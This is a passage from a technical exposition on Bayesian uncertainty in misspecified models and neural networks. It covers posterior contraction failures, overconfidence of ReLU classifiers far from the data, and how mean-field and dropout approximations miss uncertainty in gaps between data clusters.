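The width of the narrowing posterior can be wrong too. If a model is well specified and fairly smooth, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that the posterior approaches a bell curve as wide as the estimate's sampling variation as data accumulate. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews what happens when the model is wrong. Under suitable conditions the posterior still approaches a bell curve, but its width generally no longer matches the sampling variation. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that the resulting intervals can be too narrow or too wide, depending on the truth. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that their coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

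For the line fitted to the parabola, the posterior can slightly understate or overstate how much the fit varies from study to study. The posterior standard deviation of the line's height at $x=3$ is 0.034. If the study were repeated, the fitted height would vary with a standard deviation of 0.038 with new random inputs each time, or 0.028 with the same evenly spaced inputs. Correcting the posterior's width would make it match this variation, but the corrected width would still be far smaller than the error of 6.17.

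### A posterior that fails to settle

The posterior does not always contract to the best hypothesis when all of them are wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a simple regression problem where this contraction fails. For each data point they tossed a fair coin. On heads they drew $x$ at random between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to noise around zero. On tails they placed the point at exactly (0, 0). Their model contained polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and was wrong only in assuming the same amount of noise everywhere. The best prediction, $y=0$ at every $x$, was among the hypotheses and had substantial prior probability.

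As data accumulated, the posterior moved towards more and more complex polynomials, which predicted badly. The points at (0, 0) caused this, even though they lie exactly on the right curve. When the noise really was constant, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well. In a related experiment with one large model instead of many nested ones, the posterior eventually converged to the right answer, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed.

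They propose raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which makes each observation count for less, and choosing the power by how well the model predicts each new point from the earlier ones. A power of about 0.4 restored good predictions in the polynomial example. They say that whether the same failure occurs in real data needs further study. The example refutes the common belief that the posterior of a wrong model always converges to the model's best approximation, and it shows that the conclusions of the known theorems can fail when their conditions don't hold. A straight-line model with three parameters meets those conditions, so its posterior contracts as the table suggests.

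### Posteriors that stay wide when the model is wrong

Several statisticians have proposed replacing the posterior with a distribution that doesn't collapse. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, score the averaged forecast instead of averaging the scores of individual settings. In the formula above, this moves the average over $\theta$ inside the logarithm:

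$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big]+\frac1n\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

If the model contains the truth, the new distribution contracts to the truth, as the ordinary posterior does. If the model is seriously wrong, the new distribution stays spread out no matter how much data arrive, and it weights each setting roughly by the share of the data that setting explains best. With the two clusters of measurements, it would put half its weight near −3 and half near 3.

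McLatchie and colleagues argue that this is closer to what scientists mean by uncertainty. Their examples include the Hubble tension in cosmology, where measurements of the universe's expansion rate contradict the standard model's prediction. More measurements of the same kind would concentrate a Bayesian posterior around the model's best parameters without making cosmologists more confident in the model itself. However, the new distribution has no simple rule for adding another observation, and its density has no explicit formula. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) eases the computation with an approximation whose density can be evaluated at any point, and applies it to spatial data, physics simulations and epidemiology.

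Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, study a problem much like the parabola. Physicists often fit a fast model to the output of a slow simulation, such as a quantum-chemistry calculation of the energy of a group of atoms. The simulation has almost no noise, the fast model cannot match every output, and training data are plentiful. Standard Bayesian uncertainty then vanishes while the errors remain. Swinburne and Perez prove that the loss of the averaged forecast diverges as the noise goes to zero unless, for every training point, the distribution over parameters includes some settings that fit that point exactly. They build such a distribution for linear models by finding, for each point, the best overall fit that passes through it. Training takes about twice as long as ordinary Bayesian regression, and the resulting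 spread gave good bounds on test errors on synthetic data and thousand-dimensional datasets from atomic simulation.

Remedies of this kind estimate the model's error from its errors on the available data. Applied to the parabola without noise, the method of Swinburne and Perez produces lines with slopes between 0.75 and 1.25. Their predictions at $x=3$ run from 2.25, for the line through (0, 0), to 3.5, for the line through (1, 1). These lines give a far more realistic range than a standard deviation that shrinks towards zero, and they cover every point on the parabola between $x=0$ and $x=1$. But the true value at $x=3$ is 9. The curvature that causes small errors within the range of the data causes much larger ones outside it, and a model made only of straight lines cannot represent curvature.

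### Gaussian processes return to the prior

A Gaussian process avoids committing to a particular shape of curve. Its prior consists of an average function, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After $n$ observations $\mathbf y$ at inputs $X$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the function at a new input has

$$\text{mean}=k(x,X)\,\big(K+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}\mathbf{y},\qquad \text{variance}=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,\big(K+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}k(X,x)$$

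where $K$ contains the covariances between the observed inputs. The variance is the prior variance minus whatever the data have explained. A common kernel is $k(x,x')=v\,e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$, under which the covariance between two values fades as the inputs move apart. Far from the data, $k(x,X)$ is practically zero. The mean then returns to zero and the variance to $v$, as if the data didn't exist.

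Suppose two analysts fit Gaussian processes with length scale $\ell=0.3$ to the 1,000 points from the parabola, one using a prior standard deviation of 1 and the other 10. Their curves are almost identical between 0 and 1. At $x=3$ both predict 0, with standard deviations of about 1 and 10. The true value is 9, which is nine standard deviations away for the first analyst and less than one for the second. At $x=30$ the true value is 900, and both analysts are far too confident because their standard deviations are still about 1 and 10.

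The Gaussian process improves on the straight line because it becomes much less certain outside the data, so either analyst would at least know that the forecast at $x=3$ has almost no support from the data. But the size of the stated risk comes from the prior. Data between 0 and 1 can help to choose $v$ and $\ell$ only if we assume that the function varies in the same way everywhere.

Not every Gaussian process returns to a fixed level. Bayesian linear regression with a normal prior is a Gaussian process whose kernel grows as the inputs move away from zero. If a neural network is infinitely wide and trains until it fits the data, its average output over random starting weights equals the posterior mean of a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the network's architecture. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) use this fact to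 study networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They prove that for fully connected ReLU networks, some datasets make the average output grow without bound far from the data. If a ReLU network contains even one layer normalization, a common operation that rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size, the kernel is bounded and so is the average output.

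Ziomek and colleagues also trained small networks of ordinary width on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Without layer normalization, the networks' predictions continued in a straight line from the edge of the data. With layer normalization, they soon leveled off. Both kinds of network are therefore wrong about the parabola far from the data, which shows that an upper limit on the output does not guarantee accuracy. The limit does prevent absurdly large outputs, which matters if a network controls the voltage in a robot arm.

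The guarantee also depends on how the network is trained. The paper shows that even with layer normalization, some parameter settings can fit the training data perfectly and produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Gradient descent from a standard initialization avoids these settings when the network is infinitely wide, but a Bayesian posterior gives weight to every setting that fits, in proportion to its prior. A proof about trained networks therefore doesn't apply to posterior averages of the same architecture.

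### Why ReLU classifiers become certain

In classification, the forecast is a set of class probabilities, and its confidence is the highest of them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of nearly any ReLU classifier with fixed weights tends to 1 as its input moves away. If $f_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

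$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r}e^{f_r(\alpha x)}}=1$$

The fraction is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The proof uses the fact that each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off at a given input. While this pattern stays the same, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. A straight path from $x$ directly away from the origin can't re-enter a region it has left, so it must eventually stay in one region. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit, so the softmax probability for that class approaches 1. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the scores gives a confidence of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

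The theorem requires only that no two classes have scores with identical slopes within a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition everywhere. They also point out that temperature scaling, a common calibration method, can't help. It divides all scores by a constant, which slows the growth of the gap between them but doesn't stop it.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each unit responds only to inputs near a stored training point, so far from the data all scores fade to zero and the classes become almost equally probable. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance beyond which the probabilities are equal to within a chosen margin. For example, with ten classes, a decay rate of 1 and weights whose total difference between any two classes is at most 10, every class probability lies within 0.01 of 0.1 once the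 nearest training point is more than about 2.2 units away.

Averaging several ReLU networks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies what happens when one input feature grows without limit, as when a patient's record contains an extreme value for one blood test. It covers deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and other averages over a finite number of networks. Under a mild condition on the slopes, the maximum probability, the variance between networks, the entropy and the mutual information all settle at fixed values as the feature moves further from the data.

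The level at which they settle depends on how the networks disagree. Far from the data, each network typically gives one class a probability approaching 1, so the average entropy of the individual forecasts goes to zero and all remaining uncertainty counts as epistemic. If eight of ten networks predict one class and two predict another, the mutual information is 0.72 bits. If all ten predict the same class, it is zero, and the ensemble's forecast is as confident as any single network's. In experiments on a two-dimensional toy dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large open regions of constant certainty for dropout and ordinary ensembles. These regions were less evident in an ensemble trained to make its members differ.

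### A distribution over the weights keeps confidence below 1

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a bell-shaped distribution over a network's weights changes the limit. Their proof covers classifiers with two classes. In the simplest case, the distribution covers only the weights of the last layer and all earlier layers stay fixed. Let $\phi$ be the features that the earlier layers compute from the input, $\mu$ the average of the last-layer weights and $\Sigma$ their covariance. The score $w^\top\phi$ then has a mean of $\mu^\top\phi$ and a variance of $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$, and a standard approximation to the averaged forecast is

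$$p(y=1\mid x,D)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

As the input moves away, the features grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator grows at the same rate, and so does the square root in the denominator, so their ratio approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence far away is at most

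$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are most certain. A similar bound holds when the distribution covers all layers. Under this approximation, the averaged forecast crosses 50% at the same inputs as the original network, so adding the distribution doesn't change which class the model chooses.

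The bound is always below 1 but can be extremely close to it. The proof doesn't require the distribution over the weights to approximate the posterior well, and it doesn't show that the resulting confidence is right. That confidence depends on $\Sigma$, which in a Laplace approximation depends on the prior and the data. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a broader prior lowers confidence far from the data, and that the forecast approaches that of the MAP estimate as the prior variance goes to zero. They advise against making the prior as broad as possible, because this would also lower confidence near the training data, where high confidence is justified.

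### One weight

A classifier with one input and one weight shows how the data set this limit. Let the probability of class 1 be $\sigma(wx)$, and suppose the posterior for $w$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. As $x$ grows, $\sigma(wx)$ tends to 1 for every positive $w$ and to 0 for every negative $w$. The exact posterior average therefore tends to the posterior probability that the weight is positive:

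$$\lim_{x\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma(wx)\big]=P(w>0\mid D)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the limit is $\Phi(1)$, or 0.84. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it is $\Phi(4)$, or 0.99997.

| Input | MAP estimate (w = 2) | Average, standard deviation 2 | Average, standard deviation 0.5 |
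|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| x = 5 | 0.99995 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.84 | 0.99997 |

The approximation behind the bound of Kristiadi and colleagues gives limits of 0.83 for the wider posterior and 0.998 for the narrower one. For the narrower posterior, it overstates the chance of class 0 about fiftyfold, whereas sampling tends to understate that chance. A sample of 100 weights from this posterior would include a negative weight only about 0.3% of the time, so the computed confidence would nearly always tend to 1.

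The standard deviation of a posterior is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it from 2 to 0.5 takes about 16 times as much data. Even if all the data come from inputs between −1 and 1, they raise the confidence at $x=100$ from 0.84 to 0.99997.

If the same weight governs outcomes at every input, this confidence is justified, since the data have established the weight's sign. But the data provide no test of that assumption. Suppose that the classes are equally common beyond $x=10$. Under the wider posterior, the forecast's loss there is 0.17 nats when class 1 occurs and 1.84 when class 0 occurs. Under the narrower posterior, the loss when class 0 occurs is 10.4, so the extra data have made the forecast much worse.

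An analyst who had thought of this possibility could include it as a hypothesis. Giving it a prior probability of 10% would lower the forecast beyond 10 to 0.9 × 0.99997 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.95. More data below 10 would never change that 10%, because both hypotheses make the same predictions there. Whether contraction helps or harms therefore depends on which hypotheses it does not rule out. A lack of contraction can also cause errors, as it did in experiments with near-exact posteriors, where the training data never constrained some of the weights.

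### Adding variance that grows with distance

The limit stays above 50% because the mean of the score and its standard deviation grow at the same rate. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace this to the network's finite number of ReLU units, with which the variance of the score grows with the square of the distance. If there are infinitely many units, spaced evenly along the input axis, the variance grows with the cube of the distance, because new units keep switching on as the input moves away and each adds uncertainty.

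Infinitely many extra units cannot be trained, but together they form a Gaussian process with a simple kernel. In one dimension its prior variance at $x$ is $\tau^2|x|^3/3$, where $\tau$ sets the scale. The paper adds this process to the score of a trained network. The process has mean zero, so the average score doesn't change, and its effect is negligible near the origin, where the data are assumed to lie. The paper proves that with $C$ classes the confidence far from the data tends to $1/C$, which is complete uncertainty. Unlike the earlier proof, this one covers any number of classes.

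Confidence can decline slowly. For the one-weight classifier whose weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, adding the process with $\tau^2=0.03$ makes the variance of the score $0.25x^2+0.01x^3$. Confidence is still about 0.999 at $x=10$, then falls to 0.96 at $x=100$, 0.73 at $x=1{,}000$ and 0.58 at $x=10{,}000$. A larger $\tau$ would make it fall faster but would also add uncertainty closer to the data.

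Kristiadi and colleagues tested the extension on four image datasets by multiplying all pixel values by a growing factor. The ordinary Bayesian network, a Laplace approximation over the last layer, never reached complete uncertainty. It did worst on MNIST's handwritten digits, where its confidence stayed far above the ideal 0.1. The extended network reached the ideal after fairly little scaling.

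The basic version has little effect on less extreme inputs, since the added variance is tiny near the data. The extended version therefore also adds a Gaussian process to each hidden layer's representation, where an unusual image may lie further from the training data than it does in raw pixels. The paper measures how well the uncertainty separates familiar images from those of other datasets, using a detector's false positive rate (lower is better) at a true positive rate of 95%.

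| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| With extension, tuned on ordinary images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| With extension, also tuned on noise images | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The gain is large for MNIST and modest for the harder datasets. Tuning the scale on noise images as well as ordinary ones improved detection but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. A single scale for each layer can't add much variance to unfamiliar images while adding little to nearby familiar ones.

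### Do limits matter for bounded inputs?

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem about infinite distance doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel brightness is bounded and so an image can't move away from the data forever. The images that cause problems for classifiers in practice are rotated, blurred or of an unfamiliar object, and they lie well within those bounds. A proof that confidence tends to 0.84, or to $1/C$, doesn't establish a classifier's confidence on any of them.

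For bounded inputs, Hein and colleagues proposed instead training the network to give low confidence on images of noise and on the most misleading images close to them. This lowered confidence on noise and on images from other datasets, but Kristiadi and colleagues later noted that it doesn't work when the scaling factor is large. A method that works at moderate distances can thus fail in the limit. The basic infinite-feature extension has the opposite weakness, since it can fail at moderate distances.

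The objection is weaker for measurements without a natural maximum, such as prices, doses and many laboratory results. Ulmer and Cinà focus on covariate shift because it is especially common in changing environments such as health care. How quickly a model approaches its limit also matters. In the one-weight example, confidence under the wider posterior matches its limit to two decimal places at $x=5$. Confidence also leveled off at a finite distance in the toy experiments of Kristiadi and colleagues. Categories such as blood type can't be scaled, and Ulmer and Cinà leave them to future work.

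None of these theorems about infinite distance applies in a gap between two clusters of data, because the clusters on either side limit the distance to the nearest observation.

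## Approximate posteriors that miss uncertainty in gaps between the data

Suppose an engineer tests an alloy at low and high temperatures. A Bayesian neural network trained on the results should make less certain predictions at the untested temperatures in between, but with the two most popular approximations, it often doesn't. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020) asked whether the model or the approximation causes this. If the exact posterior had equally little uncertainty in the gap, the cause would be the network or its prior. Otherwise, the approximation has lost uncertainty that the exact posterior contains, either because its family of distributions includes no good match or because training doesn't select one.

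### What the theorems rule out

The theorems concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a numerical output $f(x)$. The variance of $f(x)$ here includes only epistemic uncertainty.

Take mean-field inference first, where every weight has its own independent bell curve. Let $r$ be a point on the line segment between $p$ and $q$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(r)\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}\,f(p)+\mathrm{Var}\,f(q)$$

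if the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$ are. The same bound holds if only one input changes along the segment, that input passes through zero, and it is closer to zero at $r$ than at either end. These conditions are less special than they look, because practitioners usually shift their inputs to have an average of zero, which puts the origin in the middle of the data. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters, it can't exceed 0.02 in the stretch between them that the theorem covers. The standard deviation can therefore rise from 0.10 to 0.14 at most, however wide the gap.

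Monte Carlo dropout is even more restricted. If it drops hidden units but not inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so the variance at any point on a line segment is at most the larger of the variances at the two ends. Dropping inputs as well removes the convexity, but the variance at the origin still can't exceed the highest variance among any set of points that surrounds it.

Both results follow from the form of the approximating distribution alone, so a better optimizer or a different prior can't help. To check this, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units directly to match a variance curve with a bump in the middle, but neither approximation could match it.

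### Why independent weights can't produce a bump

The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x))+b$, where $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, and $\psi$ is the ReLU. With dropout on hidden units only, the first layer is fixed and all the randomness is in the output weights. Because these are independent, their variances simply add:

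$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\psi(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}(b)$$

Each squared term is zero on one side and an upward-curving parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, which proves the dropout theorem. If the output weights were correlated, the formula would also contain the terms $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,w_j)\,\psi(a_i)\,\psi(a_j)$. These can be negative, so they could lower the variance at the data while leaving it high in the gap.

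Two hidden units are enough to show this. Let $f(x)=w_1\psi(x+1)+w_2\psi(x)$, and suppose the data fix the output at zero for $x=-1$ and $x=1$. The output at $x=1$ is $2w_1+w_2$, so any pair of weights with $w_2=-2w_1$ fits. For each such pair, $f$ is tent-shaped over the gap, with an unknown height $w_1$.

| Distribution of the output weights | Variance at x = −1 | Variance at x = 0 | Variance at x = 1 |
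|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, w₂ = −2w₁, with Var(w₁) = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent, with the same variances | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Independent, scaled down to fit the data | 0 | 0.00125 | 0.01 |

With independent weights, keeping the uncertainty in the gap ruins the fit at $x=1$. Scaling both variances down until the fit is acceptable also removes nearly all the uncertainty in the gap.

The mean-field theorem needs one more step because the first-layer weights are random too. The law of total variance splits the variance into two parts. The first is the average of the expression above over the first-layer weights, which is still convex. The second is a sum of the variances of the individual hidden units, each multiplied by a non-negative number. These unit variances aren't convex, but along the lines in the theorem each one grows from the origin towards one end of the segment, and is at least as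 large on that side as at the same distance on the other. A unit's variance at $r$ is therefore no more than its variance at the end towards which it grows. That end is $p$ for some units and $q$ for others, so the bound is the sum of the variances at both ends.

### Checking against the exact posterior

Exact Bayesian inference for a straight line also gives a convex variance, as the formula for the line fitted to a parabola showed, so a convex variance isn't in itself a mistake. To show that the approximation was at fault, Foong and colleagues needed to compare it with the exact posterior of the same network, or something very close to it.

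Two methods stood in for the exact posterior: HMC, with 250,000 samples for a network with a single hidden layer, and the Gaussian process that a Bayesian network converges to as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. The networks had 50 hidden units, and the data were two clusters of two-dimensional inputs, centred near (−1, −1) and (1, 1). HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable results, with much more uncertainty near the origin, between the clusters, than near the data. Mean-field inference and dropout gave no more uncertainty between the clusters than at them.

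In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a ReLU network on a one-dimensional dataset with a gap. They fixed the first layer and treated the output weights as independent in the approximate posterior. The predictive variance was convex, as the proof requires. When they kept the first layer fixed but computed the exact posterior over the output weights, including their correlations, the uncertainty increased in the gap. The independence assumption had therefore prevented that increase.

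But correlated output weights aren't always enough. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, studied networks with fixed lower layers and an exact posterior over the last layer, and found that ordinary training can leave them drastically overconfident where data are scarce. The last layer can only combine the features it receives, and training for a good fit doesn't require those features to vary in the gap. Lorsung's remedy trains several extra outputs on the same features and penalizes similarity between them, so that the features have to support different predictions in the gap.

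### Removing the middle of real datasets

Researchers usually test regression methods on a set of small public datasets from the UCI repository, choosing the test points at random, so almost every test point has training points all around it. Foong and colleagues instead sorted each dataset by one input at a time, held out the middle third as the test set and trained on the rest. The table gives average log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units (a smooth alternative to ReLUs). The outcomes are continuous, so the scores are logarithms of densities and can be positive.

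| Method | Energy, random test points | Energy, middle held out | Naval, random test points | Naval, middle held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Variational, with correlations | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Linearized Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

Mean-field inference looks excellent on random test points, but on the held-out middle of the Naval data it does worse than the MAP estimate, which has no parameter uncertainty. A score of −385 is roughly what a forecaster would get if its typical error were 28 times its stated standard deviation. With ReLUs, the mean-field score was −1,962.

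The two methods that did far better both allow correlations between weights. Linearized Laplace starts from the ordinary Laplace approximation, then replaces the network with a linear approximation in the weights, which gives a formula for the predictive variance. It was the only method that did well on random test points and avoided the worst failures in the gaps. But the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of weights, so the full version is practical only for small networks.

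On the other seven datasets the gap caused no collapse, and mean-field inference scored about as well as linearized Laplace. The Energy scores are also noisy, with a standard error of 59 for the mean-field network. The test therefore shows that the failure can be catastrophic on real data, but not that it is common. As Lorsung points out, log-likelihood measures how well the stated uncertainty matches the outcomes, so a method that does not account for the gap will still score well whenever the outcomes there are easy to interpolate.

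### When the uncertainty chooses the data

In active learning, a model selects which points to label, so missing uncertainty leads to bad choices. Foong and colleagues tested this on Naval, a set of 11,934 records from ship propulsion plants with 14 inputs. Most of its variation runs along a single direction, so many points lie roughly between others. Each model started with five labelled points, then received 50 more labels one at a time, each for the point where its predictive variance was highest. The table compares its final test error with the error after 50 random choices. Always predicting the average would give an error near 1.

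| Method | One hidden layer, own choices | One hidden layer, random | Four hidden layers, own choices | Four hidden layers, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Letting the model choose its own data points cut the error by about two thirds for the Gaussian process but multiplied it by six for the mean-field network with one hidden layer. That network never selected points from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the origin. After 50 choices, its uncertainty was still lowest at clusters near the origin that it had never sampled and highest at outer clusters that it had sampled heavily. Dropout failed differently because its uncertainty didn't fall at clusters it had already sampled, so it kept selecting points from them.

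Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, warns that active learning is a poor test of an approximate posterior because the selected points are a biased sample, which can distort results for reasons unrelated to the posterior's quality. Here the Gaussian process also learned from a biased sample but still benefited greatly from active learning, and the mean-field network ignored the clusters one would expect from the theorem. Some of the difference arose because the mean-field network also fit the data less well. With four hidden layers and random points, its error was already twice that of the Gaussian process.

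### Whether depth solves the problem

The theorems apply only to networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as desired, under either approximation (as long as dropout is not applied to the inputs). In the mean-field construction, one unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired mean, shifted to keep it positive, and another computes the square root of the desired variance, $\sqrt{h(x)}$. The weight from this second unit to the output has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other weights are practically fixed. The output then has variance $h(x)$, which can be arbitrarily large in the gap.

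However, all the uncertainty in this construction comes from a single random weight, so the outputs across the whole gap rise and fall together. The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input separately and doesn't extend to joint forecasts.

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) are more optimistic about depth. In *Liberty or Depth*, they argue that a deep network with independent weights can match a shallow one with correlated weights. In a linear network, the layers multiply into a single matrix, whose entries can be correlated even if no two weights are. For instance, if two entries are $uv_1$ and $uv_2$, with $v_1$ fixed near 1 and $v_2$ near −1, a random $u$ moves them in opposite directions. Three layers of weights are enough to make every pair of entries correlated. *Liberty or Depth* also proves that two wide hidden layers can reproduce the whole predictive distribution at any input,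 not just its mean and variance.

To test this on real posteriors, they drew HMC samples for networks of about 1,000 weights on a toy classification problem. They then fitted two Gaussians to a single peak of the posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Ignoring the correlations made the approximation much worse in shallow networks, but the effect was much smaller in deeper ones. On large image datasets, methods with and without correlations got similar scores.

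These results establish that good mean-field solutions exist in deep networks, but Farquhar and colleagues state that their proof doesn't show training will find them. Foong and colleagues tested whether it does on the two-cluster problem, using up to ten hidden layers. At 300 points along the line between the clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the limiting Gaussian process by that of the approximation. Mean-field inference and dropout were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers didn't help. Lowering the prior variance made the approximations less overconfident in the gap but more underconfident at the data. Results were similar for randomly placed clusters in five dimensions.

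They also fitted a network with two hidden layers directly to a reference mean and variance, with the variance growing in the gap, and then gradually switched to the ordinary variational objective. The uncertainty in the gap disappeared again. Since the optimizer started very close to a good solution, the objective itself must be at least partly responsible. It rewards closeness to the posterior over the weights, and a distribution can score well on that measure while its predictions in the gap are far too confident.

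Farquhar and colleagues reply that these experiments are small, and that the one-layer theorem weakens as the number of inputs grows. It bounds the variance throughout a box around the origin by the sum of the variances at the corners, and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners. The theorem also covers a classifier's raw scores but not the decisions based on them. They present a network with three hidden layers that becomes less certain in a gap, though not by as much as HMC. This result comes from a single run on one-dimensional data. They picked a "temperature" (the balance between prior and data) of 65 from a range of 0.1 to 100, whereas standard Bayesian inference sets it at 1.

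For regression with a few inputs, such as dose, time or location, the experiments support Foong and colleagues. The question is harder to settle for large image classifiers because nobody has an exact posterior for comparison, and similar benchmark scores could mean that both kinds of approximation miss the same uncertainty. The problem can also occur in classification. Haußmann and colleagues trained classifiers on two overlapping clusters with a square of data removed. The mean-field network's uncertainty in the missing square appeared as aleatoric, as if more data there would not help. HMC most clearly separated uncertainty due to overlap from uncertainty due to missing data.

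### Newer approximations

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) explains why mean-field inference overestimates predictive variance for some inputs and underestimates it for others. It studies Bayesian linear regression, where both the exact and mean-field posteriors have formulas. Suppose a model has two inputs that were always equal in the training data, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. The data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. Suppose the data raise the precision (one divided by the variance) from 1 to 101 in the direction where the inputs are equal, and leave it at 1 in the direction where they are opposite. The mean-field solution gives each weight a precision of 51, halfway between the two.

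| New input, of length 1 | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs equal, as in training | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 1.98 |
| Inputs opposite, never seen | 1 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |

The two ratios average exactly 1, and Odgers and colleagues prove that such ratios always do across the principal directions of the exact posterior. An approximation with too little uncertainty in some directions must therefore have too much in others. They also prove that, averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance is at least as large as the exact variance. The same pattern appeared in the two-cluster experiment, where the approximations were underconfident at the data and overconfident between the clusters.

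Rescaling the uncertainty by a single factor can't fix this. In the example, familiar inputs need about half the mean-field variance and unfamiliar ones need 51 times as much. For models with 500 fixed features on the UCI datasets, the best scaling factor was below 1 for test points similar to the training data. It was always higher for unfamiliar points, and often above 1.

Adding weights changes which error dominates. If 1,024 inputs always moved together and the data supplied the same information as before, the mean-field variance would be 0.91 in every direction. That is nearly right for unfamiliar inputs, but 92 times too large for familiar ones. Odgers and colleagues found tentative signs of this in neural networks, where widening the layers from 16 units to 512 made a mean-field network's predictions much less certain at its training data. A very wide network could have suitably high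 uncertainty in a gap simply because it had learned little about its uncertainty anywhere.

The natural remedy is to restore the correlations without storing the full table of them, which would have a row and a column for every weight. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) divides the directions in which the weights can move into those that change the network's fit to the training data and those that don't, and gives each group a single variance. In the two-weight example, this matches the exact posterior, with a variance of 0.0099 in the direction where the inputs are equal and 1 in the direction where they are opposite. In a large network, finding the two groups takes repeated calculations over the training data but doesn't require the full table.

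Fadel and colleagues report better results than a wide range of other methods across several tasks and datasets, so correlated posteriors are no longer confined to tiny networks. But benchmark scores alone can't establish that the uncertainty in a gap is right. Mean-field inference did well on UCI data until researchers held out the middle of the data.

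## Experiments with near-exact posteriors on shifted inputs

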